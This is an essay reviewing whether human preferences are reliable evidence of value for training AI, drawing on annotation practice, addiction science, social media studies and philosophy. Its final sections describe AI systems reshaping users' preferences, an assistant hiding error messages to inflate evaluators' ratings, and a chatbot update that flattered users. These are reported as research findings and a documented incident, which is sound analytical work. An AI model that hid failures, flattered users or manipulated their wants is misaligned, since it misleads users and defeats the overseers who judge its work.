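Coyne classifies Bai and colleagues' 2022 Anthropic paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant as a case of evidence. Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by how much they agreed. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking.

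The Anthropic classification seems less certain. The researchers said they were evaluating training techniques and weren't trying to define the two words. They may have let the workers interpret the words because the interpretation didn't matter much for the experiment, and not because they thought the workers had special insight into harm.

Coyne also finds that both companies mixed the roles. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, which let the designers' views influence the workers' judgments. OpenAI asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which would be odd to ask people who only had to imitate the designers. It also told annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards. If some annotators follow company policy, others follow their own opinion, and others follow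 what they think the public believes, it is hard to say what their combined judgments are evidence of.

Whether desires are evidence of value matters directly only when the annotators' role is to provide evidence. When their role is to extend the designers' judgment, their choices are evidence of what the designers want, and whether the designers want good things is a further question. Even annotators whose role is to provide evidence often report judgments, such as that an answer is false, rather than desires. The question "Which do you prefer?" comes closest to asking for a desire, but Coyne points out that people who answer it may not be giving evidence about anything, and that developers could treat the question as an invitation for those people to decide.

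Coyne recommends that developers separate the qualities they want and collect annotations differently for each. Designers are entitled to settle matters of style, for example, while a representative group should decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on a political controversy. For factual questions such as whether a medication dose is correct, Coyne recommends treating annotators as sources of evidence, because designers know no more about doses than annotators do. But most annotators don't know more than designers either, so developers would need to hire pharmacists.

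### Adding more people

If annotators do provide evidence about facts, developers might hope to make up for weak judges with numbers. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic reason for this hope in the eighteenth century. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

P(majority is right) = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

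Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. If three judges are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two in 43.2%, so the majority is right in about 65%. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

The effect is just as strong in the other direction. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so the developers would do far better to ask one person. People have to be right more often than not on the kind of question at hand, not just well informed in general.

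Independence matters as much. If all 101 judges rely on the same newspaper and it is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 60% of the time too. A more realistic case lies between full independence and this. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on 80% of questions. On the other 20%, something misleads most people, such as a fluent answer with a subtle error, and each judge is right only 20% of the time. Each judge's average is still 60%. The majority of 101 will be right on almost all of the ordinary questions and wrong on almost all of the misleading ones, so it will be right about 80% of the time overall. Hiring a million judges wouldn't improve on that. A developer who knew only the 60% average couldn't tell whether to expect the majority to be right 98% of the time or 80%.

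Annotators who come from the same few countries and read the same instructions could easily make the same mistakes. If Street is right about evolution, all human judges share at least one source of error.

The calculation also depends on what the votes are about. Suppose 61 of 101 people prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. If they are independent judges of a fact, each right 60% of the time, and A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds in favor of A are 1.5^21, or about 5,000 to 1. If they are a sample of a community, the votes show that around 60% of its members prefer A, and a larger sample would only make that figure more precise. With a β of 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of 0.42 in either case, so the lead doesn't show whether A is a correct answer that many people failed to recognize or an answer that suits slightly more people.

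### Following choices out of respect

Someone could deny that choices are good evidence of value and still think that machines should follow them, because, as Mill argued, people are entitled to live in their own way. On this view, a man who asks a chatbot to help him plan a walk across Spain is entitled to that help whether or not his desire to go is a reliable sign that he will enjoy it.

This is a good reason to do what users ask, within limits, but it supports preference learning less than it might seem to. A waiter who has seen a customer order fish ten times can safely predict that she will order it again. If he brings it without asking, he has excellent evidence that she wants it, but he hasn't let her choose. Similarly, respecting the woman with the phone would mean letting her decide what she watches and when the feed stops, which is different from predicting what she will keep watching.

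It is even harder to see why respect for one person's choices should determine what a chatbot tells someone else. An annotator's right to run her own life doesn't give her a right to decide a stranger's tenancy dispute. Coyne agrees that a lone annotator has no authority just from being an annotator. Annotators could have authority only if they were a random or representative group, and the company would probably have to consent to it. Crowd workers whom a company hires because they agree with its designers are neither independent nor representative.

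Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, discuss what critics call the "tyranny of the crowd worker", in which annotators, or those who write their guidelines, set the standards for everyone. The models then cater mainly to the preferences of a minority.

Some researchers have tried to give representative groups real influence. In Collective Constitutional AI, one approach that Coyne describes, an outside group chooses the written principles that a model applies. In another, jury learning, the developer specifies which groups of annotators should determine the result and in what proportions. But whoever picks the jury keeps much of the power. Coyne warns that a company can advertise its annotators' independence while keeping most of the control, and so seem to have passed on some of the responsibility for any harm its chatbot does.

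### The case against relying on preferences

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that developers can't make AI ethical just by having it learn from people's existing choices. People can be mistaken, so what they do or even believe doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. Gabriel therefore sees no clear reason to give the preferences people reveal in their behavior any "weight or authority".

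Someone who regards desires as evidence of value can accept much of Gabriel's objection. A record of choices doesn't show that choices are evidence of value, just as a list of temperatures doesn't show that the thermometer works. Oddie and Railton try to establish this with philosophical arguments. The objection defeats the view that the data is enough by itself, but it doesn't show that the data is worthless once someone has defended the connection between choices and value.

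Gabriel also gives specific reasons to distrust preferences. People prefer things that harm them, and those who have had few opportunities may come to want less than they deserve. People also have preferences about how others live, including their private sexual behavior, and sometimes want others to fail.

Preferences about other people are a serious problem for anyone who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Suppose 900 residents of a town want two men to stop holding hands in public. On a simple count, the couple lose by 900 to 2. An observer who treats the desires as evidence would ask whether the residents would probably have them even if the hand-holding did no harm. If most of the 900 grew up with the same prejudice, they probably would, so their number adds almost no evidence of harm. Treating desires as evidence handles this case better than counting them, but only if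 the learner knows enough about where the desires came from, and a record of votes doesn't include that information.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to a set of assumptions they call "preferentist". Roughly, the assumptions are that people act to satisfy their preferences, that rationality means maximizing expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. They propose that systems should instead meet the standards appropriate to their roles, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

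This would change what developers ask annotators. A vegetarian who compares two recipes for roast lamb may dislike both and prefer the one that uses less meat. She can still tell which recipe a good cooking assistant would give to someone who asked for roast lamb. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods treat this kind of judgment, which is about a particular standard, as if it were an overall preference. Asking about the assistant's role is an improvement, but developers would still be relying on the annotator's judgment, now as evidence of what a good assistant does, and she could be wrong about that too.

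Researchers rarely explain how preferences are supposed to relate to values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximization. Only 29 of the papers reported how many people had rated the models' answers, and 91% didn't specify which group's values they were referring to.

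These figures probably overstate how far the field relies on preferences. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and chose from the most-cited papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. The figures also depend on the readers' judgment, and the readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Leaving values undefined isn't always a mistake. People used thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat, but they could check them against each other and against boiling water. A similar check is difficult when a paper doesn't specify whose values it is measuring.

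The best defense of preference-based training is that the alternatives also depend on human judgment. Gabriel wants AI to follow principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, and someone has to judge which principles those are. Gabriel also concedes that, in practice, developers can align AI only with beliefs about value, not with value itself. The standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose would be negotiated by people who might be ill-informed or selfish. Somebody or something would then have to apply the written standards to unforeseen cases. People can often tell that one answer is better without being able to state a rule that would pick it out. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers gave this as a reason for using human feedback, which they recommended for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

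The reply is strongest for qualities that annotators experience as they read. Someone who finds one explanation of compound interest clearer than another has just tried both, so her preference has passed a small test of the kind Railton describes. Her preference for one retirement plan over another hasn't been tested this way, and it may be thirty years before anyone finds out whether she was right.

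## Desires that mislead because of the person's own situation

A desire can mislead even after years of experience with its object. A man who has used cocaine hundreds of times knows what it is like, but he may still want it far more than he enjoys it. His desire is misleading in that its strength is out of proportion to the drug's value. Impulse and habit can make other desires too strong, and a lack of options can make them too weak. Some people want to hurt others, and whether those desires mislead depends on what we take them to be evidence of.

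### Wanting more than one enjoys

The traditional explanation of addiction was that people start taking a drug because it feels good and carry on because stopping feels bad. This leaves a lot unexplained. Nicotine isn't strongly pleasurable, withdrawal from cocaine is fairly mild, and people often relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review the alternative they proposed in 1993.

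The incentive-sensitization theory of addiction distinguishes wanting, the pull towards a thing, from liking, the enjoyment of it. On this theory, the chemical messenger dopamine produces wanting but not liking. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to reminders of it, and this change can last for years. The pull of the drug grows even if the pleasure stays the same or declines.

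Animal experiments first suggested that wanting and liking are separate. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain regions never seek food or any other reward, but they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar water in their mouths. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are also short of dopamine, give normal ratings to milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

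Experimenters have made rats want something that hurts. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) made cells in the rats' amygdala, a brain region that helps mark things as important, respond to light. They then used a laser to activate those cells whenever a rat came close to a metal rod that gave electric shocks. The rats flinched at each shock, as control rats did, but soon went back to the rod. The control rats touched it once or twice and then kept away.

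*Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025) reports a later version of the experiment, in which stimulated rats took about 14 shocks per session, compared with about 2 for the controls. The stimulated rats also climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. When the experimenters left the laser off, these rats took only 2 or 3 shocks. Enjoyment of the laser itself doesn't seem to explain the attraction, because some of the stimulated rats wouldn't work to turn on the laser alone, and they were nearly as attracted to the rod as the others.

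Warlow and colleagues also let rats choose between sugar and cocaine, and paired the laser with only one of them. By the fourth day, the rats picked the reward that came with the laser 87% of the time, while control rats picked it about half the time. Someone who fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices, with a β of 1, would score sugar 1.9 points above cocaine for some rats and 1.9 points below it for the others, depending only on which reward the experimenters had paired with the laser.

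Learning about the laser undercuts the rats' choices as evidence of what is good for them, and the shocks rebut that evidence. People with addictions can have both kinds of defeater too. If a man learns that cocaine has sensitized his brain, this undercuts his craving as evidence that cocaine is good for him. If he has also lost his job because of cocaine, that is a rebutting defeater.

A sensitized desire can look like a strong and stable preference in a record of choices. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Engineers who wanted to check desires in Railton's way would therefore need to find out how people felt about what they chose afterwards, as well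 as whether they chose it again.

The timing of a person's choices may help show whether a desire is misleading. Reminders trigger sensitized wanting, so a person may choose a drug mostly when reminders are around. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically don't crave cigarettes during a long flight until it is nearly over. But this timing doesn't prove that a desire is misleading, because the smell of bread also makes people want bread, and the bread may be good for them.

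There is strong evidence that wanting and liking can separate in rats, but the separation is usually smaller in people. One study followed drinkers for ten years and found that those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Robinson and Berridge think that in a few extreme cases, people may want a drug they don't like at all.

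Some of the most persuasive human evidence comes from Parkinson's patients. Certain drugs for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling or shopping. Robinson and Berridge also cite brain-imaging evidence of sensitized wanting in some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters, though this doesn't show that everyone who spends too long on their phone has the same problem. They accept that sensitization isn't the only cause of problematic drug use, and other researchers explain addiction mainly by relief from withdrawal, by habit or by weakened self-control.

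### Impulse and habit online

The evidence about phones is more direct. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, recruited in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The participants installed software that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers let randomly chosen participants set daily time limits for their apps, which took effect the next day. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them through the final weeks. On average, having this option reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. People who were happy with every choice they made on their phones would have no reason to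 pay for this. This suggests that many participants knew they were making the error of nearness that Hume described.

The researchers also offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, its members still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This lasting effect is what one would expect if use is partly a habit.

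Because of habit, as with autoplay, the woman's evenings of videos aren't independent evidence, since her viewing time is partly an effect of earlier viewing. But a habit doesn't always make a desire misleading. A beginner at the piano may practice more this month because she practiced last month and has started to enjoy it.

In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that participants would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the apps, or 31% less time, if they had no self-control problems. This estimate comes from a model and depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. It is larger than the 22 minutes they measured because the model also counts the habit that builds up when people give in to temptation day after day.

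If someone sets a limit on how long they will watch, that limit is a rebutting defeater for their later desire to keep watching, because it shows they didn't think the extra time would be worth it. How much the limit counts against the desire depends on whether people judge better in advance than in the moment. Someone who sets the limit at noon may see that she needs sleep, but she may also underestimate how much she will want to unwind later.

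The payments raised an index of self-reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary), mainly because people could concentrate better. The limits raised it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from chance. Neither had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many people want to use their phones less, but only modest evidence that using them less for a few weeks makes their lives better.

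It also doesn't show that social media is bad for its users overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms provide benefits that various studies put at $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The participants weren't representative of American adults, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became as popular as they are now.

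Even if people spend the right amount of time online, they may spend it on posts they would rather not see. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They showed each user the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them, based on predictions of what they would reply to, share or linger over, and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. For each post, users said whether they wanted to see others like it.

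Users rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The posts it chose also expressed more anger and more hostility to the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so by that measure it looked like an improvement, even though it chose political posts that users said they wanted less.

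Milli and colleagues then ranked the same posts by what users had said they wanted. The new ranking contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. What people say they want may therefore have its own bias. This part of the study was exploratory and drew on only about 20 posts per user.

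*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the average match with users' values was 0.30 for posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 for posts the algorithm promoted. The algorithm therefore tended to promote posts that went slightly against users' values.

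The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When Epstein and colleagues repeated their study, the figure for Democrats was similar, but the figure for Republicans was slightly above zero. These results are consistent with those of Milli and colleagues but don't replicate them, because the two teams measured different things.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies partly explain the mismatch. The posts that people liked or shared tended to fit their values, but the posts they replied to barely did, presumably because people often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If people reply to posts they hate as readily as to posts they value, a reply to a post has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't count as a sign that they want more posts like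 it. This explanation is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and their data on individual likes, shares and replies came from only 149 people.

### Desires that shrink to fit the options

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain what he called adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't have without realizing that this is happening. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to be content with little, and from finding out by experience that something isn't worth having, as the fox would have done if it had tasted the grapes and found them sour.

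The lack of a desire can also mislead. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry region of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. At first they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. After a government program encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

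If women who have never had clean water don't ask for it whether or not it would benefit them, their silence is poor evidence that they can do without it. The evidence that they need it comes from medicine. Their later demands add some evidence, because by then they knew more about their health. A skeptic could reply that the program merely talked them into wanting these things, but that is less plausible for clean water than for some of their other demands.

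Adaptive preferences are hard to detect in choice data because people can't choose options they don't have. Suppose developers train a careers chatbot on the choices of students at a school where no girl has ever gone on to study engineering. The girls seldom pick answers that mention engineering, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If a nearby college then offers places to girls and many of them immediately want to apply, their earlier lack of interest probably had more to do with their limited options than with engineering itself. Without a change like this, the developers can't tell from the data whether the girls had considered engineering and decided against it.

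Adapting to one's options can also be sensible. A climber who loses the use of his legs may take up chess and come to love it. He isn't mistaken about chess, and he doesn't have to believe that climbing was never any good. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. The climber would probably endorse his love of chess, but the fox probably wouldn't endorse his dislike of grapes if he were honest with himself about why he had gone off them.

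Other desires that look adaptive reflect accurate judgments about bad options. Suppose a woman stays with a cruel husband because she would lose her home and her children if she left. Her choice is good evidence that staying is better for her than leaving with nothing, and she knows far more about both options than an outsider does. But it is very weak evidence about whether she would be better off leaving with an income and custody of her children. An observer would be wrong to conclude from her choice that she likes her marriage or that she can't judge her own interests.

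The second mistake is also insulting. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan criticizes the tendency to see women in other cultures as dupes of their traditions. She discusses veiled women in Delhi who disliked some things about veiling, valued others, and were making the best bargain they could. Observers may also be quicker to suspect adaptation in poor women than in rich men, who have had just as much opportunity to adapt to their circumstances.

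Nussbaum partly avoids this objection by arguing that governments should give people opportunities without forcing them to use them. Someone with plenty of food, for example, can still choose to fast. So an official who doubts that the women's silence means they don't need clean water can provide a supply without overriding any choice they have made. The insult is harder to avoid when helping someone means stopping them from doing what they want.

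Elster and Nussbaum rely on arguments and examples, which make it very plausible that desires sometimes shrink in this way. But an observer can't use them to work out how often this happens or how much to discount a particular person's lack of interest.

### Desires to harm or dominate others

Suppose a manager wants to humiliate a rival in front of their colleagues, and would enjoy it as much as he expects. Like a bully's desire to be cruel, his desire is good evidence only of what would please him.

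On Oddie's account, the manager's desire to humiliate the woman is an error about value, because her humiliation seems good to him but would be bad. Her own aversion to it is a strong rebutting defeater, since she would be the one to suffer. If he wants to humiliate her out of envy, that also undercuts his desire as evidence, because he would want to do it whether or not she deserved it.

Harsanyi judged what is good for people by their own preferences, so he couldn't easily say that the manager was wrong about his own good. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he argues instead that some preferences shouldn't count in deciding what is best for society, including those that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He excludes them because utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards people, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person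 hurt another.

This exclusion matters when many people share the malice. Suppose the manager would gain 5 points from the humiliation and his rival would lose 8. We could reject it just by adding up the points. But if four colleagues would each gain 1 point of enjoyment from watching, the gains would total 9 and outweigh the loss. Harsanyi would count none of those 9 points. Excluding them requires a moral judgment that this kind of enjoyment doesn't count. Better data about how much everyone enjoyed the meeting wouldn't justify the exclusion, because the figures may already be correct.

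It can be hard to tell which preferences to exclude. A runner who wants to win also wants everyone else to lose, but few people would call that malicious. An employee may resent a colleague's higher salary because her own pay is unfair. A model trained to ignore everything employees wrote out of resentment would also ignore her legitimate complaint.

Choice data seldom records motives. A man who marks a colleague's answer as unhelpful may have spotted a mistake or may dislike the colleague, and his click looks the same in either case. Asking people what they want doesn't necessarily remove hostile preferences. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' answers, attacks on the other side were still about as common. But wanting to read an attack on one's opponents is much milder than wanting to harm them, and some of those users may have thought the attacks were fair.

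### How much doubt these cases justify

Evidence of addiction and self-control problems doesn't show that most desires are misleading. Robinson and Berridge report that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4% of patients who receive opioids for pain go on to use them problematically. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, about 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones. According to their model, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for another 13%. Discounting everyone's choices by the average amount would correct far too much for the 22% and too little for the 13%.

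Researchers also study drugs and social media partly because they expect to find problems there. Even if self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on social media, they may account for very little of the time people spend having lunch with friends.

Much of the evidence that some desires mislead comes from other desires. Allcott and colleagues relied on people's wish to limit their own use, and Milli and colleagues relied on what users said they wanted to see. If desires were generally worthless as evidence, a person's wish for a time limit would be no reason to doubt their wish to keep watching.

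## Desires and judgments changed by the system that learns from them

Cocaine and habit distort people's desires whether or not anyone is learning from those desires. But a system that learns from people's approval may be able to cause that approval, and its training rewards it for doing so. Suppose a heating system is rewarded whenever a thermometer reads 21 degrees. It could earn the reward by heating the room or by holding a flame under the thermometer. If it used the flame, the reading would no longer be evidence of how warm the room is.

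Suppose users approve of 80% of a chatbot's good answers and 40% of its bad ones, so approval has a likelihood ratio of 2. If 70% of its answers are good, users approve of 68% overall. Further training then produces a flattering style. Users approve of 80% of the flattering answers, whether good or bad, but only half of these answers are good. Because approval has risen from 68% to 80%, training favors the flattering style, even though the answers are worse and approval now has a likelihood ratio of 1. More feedback of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake. This can happen without anyone intending it, whereas the demon intended what it did to Radiowoman.

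A system can win undeserved approval by changing what people want or what they believe they are getting. A travel chatbot might persuade a man that quiet doesn't matter, so that his approval of a noisy hotel reflects what he now wants. Or it might leave out that the hotel is above a nightclub, so that he approves because he still wants quiet and wrongly thinks he is getting it.

### Changing what people want

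*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function depends on the system's past actions. As in assistance games, a quantity θ determines how the person scores each outcome, but here θ can change, and it covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each action by the system can affect both the world and θ, so the person may score the same action differently before and after θ changes.

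In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates each exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the totals over five steps are:

| Preferences used for scoring | Five exposures | Doing nothing | Recommended behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −500 | 0 | Do nothing |
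| Bob's current preferences at each step | −100 + 400 = 300 | 0 | Expose him |
| Bob's final preferences | 500 | 0 | Expose him |

Scoring by Bob's current preferences makes exposure worthwhile from the third step, but under his final preferences even a single exposure is worthwhile, because he is a conspiracy theorist by the time he looks back on it.

Serving a person's initial preferences can go wrong. Bob might already be a conspiracy theorist when the system starts learning, and the system would then try to keep him one and to win him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. It would also have held Railton's law graduate to her earlier preferences,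 though her later ones were better evidence.

The numbers alone can't show which preferences to trust. A boy might hate his first piano lesson and love all the later ones, which would give the same table as Bob's, but most people would think the lessons had done him good. Whether a changed preference is evidence of value depends on how the change came about. The boy's love of the lessons is some evidence that they are worthwhile if dull lessons would have put him off. But if Bob would have come to like the conspiracy theories whether or not they had any merit, his new enthusiasm is only evidence that they are catchy.

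Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already implicitly favor some of these preferences over others. A recommender system that maximizes clicks over time roughly follows current preferences, since people click on what they want at that moment. Standard chatbot training is closer to following final preferences, because people judge an answer after it may have influenced them. Both comparisons are simplifications.

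Shortening a system's planning horizon is only a partial solution. It rules out influence that takes many steps, or that lowers approval before raising it. Carroll and colleagues studied a simple class of cases where influence is irreversible. They proved that maximizing current preferences over a long enough horizon will favor influence if the influenced person's average score is higher, by some fixed margin, than any average the system could achieve without influence. But a short horizon can also hide harm. Clickbait gets a click today but makes the user trust the recommendations less tomorrow, and a system that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss of trust.

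They compared eight possible objectives and found problems with all of them. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, the system could only do nothing. The same objective would also stop a piano teacher from teaching a pupil who started with the same numbers as Bob.

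Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think such caution is excessive, because any system that people use a lot will influence what they want. They would let a system try to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it changes the person. It shouldn't set people's urges against their longer-term goals and values, or lead them somewhere they will later regret. It shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. And it should change their preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline:

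total over time of distance(preferences with the system, preferences under the baseline) ≤ B

Here B is the influence that designers are willing to allow, and a separate limit applies to each step.

The limit on regret wouldn't protect Bob, because Kanwal and Tran assess regret by the preferences a person ends up with, and Bob ends up glad that he saw the conspiracy theories. The limits on false beliefs and on the speed of change would have to protect him instead. Carroll and colleagues combine beliefs and preferences in θ. Modeling them separately has the advantage that a system could be allowed to interest Bob in birdwatching but not in a conspiracy that doesn't exist.

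Kanwal and Tran acknowledge they leave much open, including how to measure distance between preferences, how large B should be, and which baseline to use. They suggest the right comparison for a pupil might be a human tutor. For someone with an addiction, the preferences that would develop without intervention may be the problem. Choosing a baseline therefore requires some view about which changes are improvements. Kanwal and Tran haven't tested the proposal on people.

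### Changing what people believe they got

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Their positive feedback then rewarded the wrong behavior. Their mistake was in believing that the hand had grasped the ball, not in wanting it to.

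Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze what happens when evaluators see only part of what a system did. They assume that evaluators choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, but score each option by the value they expect it to have given what they saw. Training then favors whatever looks best to the evaluators.

In one example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log has no message about a program, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

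For example, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6, and not trying 0. If half of all attempts succeed, an honest attempt is worth 0.5 on average, and an attempt that hides any error is worth 0. But if the evaluator thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of concealing a failure, the evaluator rates a hidden failure at −0.6. The attempt that hides errors then appears to be worth 2.7, so training favors it. If the evaluator puts the chance at 90%, that attempt appears to be worth only 0.3, and training favors the honest attempt.

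Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", in which the system scores better by making people overestimate it more. The term describes the effect and doesn't require an intention to deceive. Too much suspicion causes a different problem, which they call "overjustification". If an evaluator assumes that a log with no output means the assistant did nothing, the assistant will score better by printing pages of detail that the evaluator would rather not read. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

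They proved that, in their model, if training on unlimited comparisons produces behavior that isn't really the best, and the best behavior isn't what looks best, the result must involve inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. The same result holds for direct preference optimization. The model leaves out other mistakes that real evaluators make, so the result shows that partial information is enough to cause these failures even when evaluators are otherwise ideal.

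One remedy is to work out what the evaluators believed. If developers know that an evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the positive feedback as approval of grasping the ball, not of hovering in front of it. Lang and colleagues tried this on four simulated versions of the installation problem. Ordinary training didn't find the best behavior in any of them, and training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. They attributed one of these three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't contain enough information to identify the best behavior.

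No amount of feedback would remove all of this uncertainty. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so developers can't learn from comparisons of logs how much the evaluator minds that setting.

Nobody forms beliefs about every step a complex system takes, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about a limited number of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball:

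apparent value = sum over features of (how strongly the evaluator believes it is present × how much they like it)

If developers know the feedback and the evaluator's beliefs, they can work out how much the evaluator likes each feature, and then score what the system actually did. This works only if the beliefs vary enough. If evaluators always believe that a ball the hand has grasped is also undamaged, developers can't tell from the feedback how much the evaluators value the grasp and how much they value the ball being undamaged.

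The proposal is theoretical, and developers rarely know what evaluators believed. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models in place of an exact list of human concepts, but they haven't tried it. A second camera would have been simpler for the robot hand, but their method is meant for work that people can't check even with more cameras, such as a long mathematical proof. It also wouldn't help with Bob, who knows exactly what the system showed him and approves of it.

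### Flattery

OpenAI has described a case in which users' approval helped make a chatbot worse. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

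The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favor agreeable answers. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report how much each change contributed, so the episode doesn't show that the ratings alone would have caused the problem.

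Before the release, OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. The results were good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company relied on the users' results. The user tests were a poor check on a model trained partly on users' ratings, because people who liked flattery in training would like it in testing too. The expert testers had less data, but their opinion was more independent because they were judging the model against a description of how it should behave.

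In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users grow tired of flattery or see how it has affected them, but it would help less if flattery also changes how they judge those effects.

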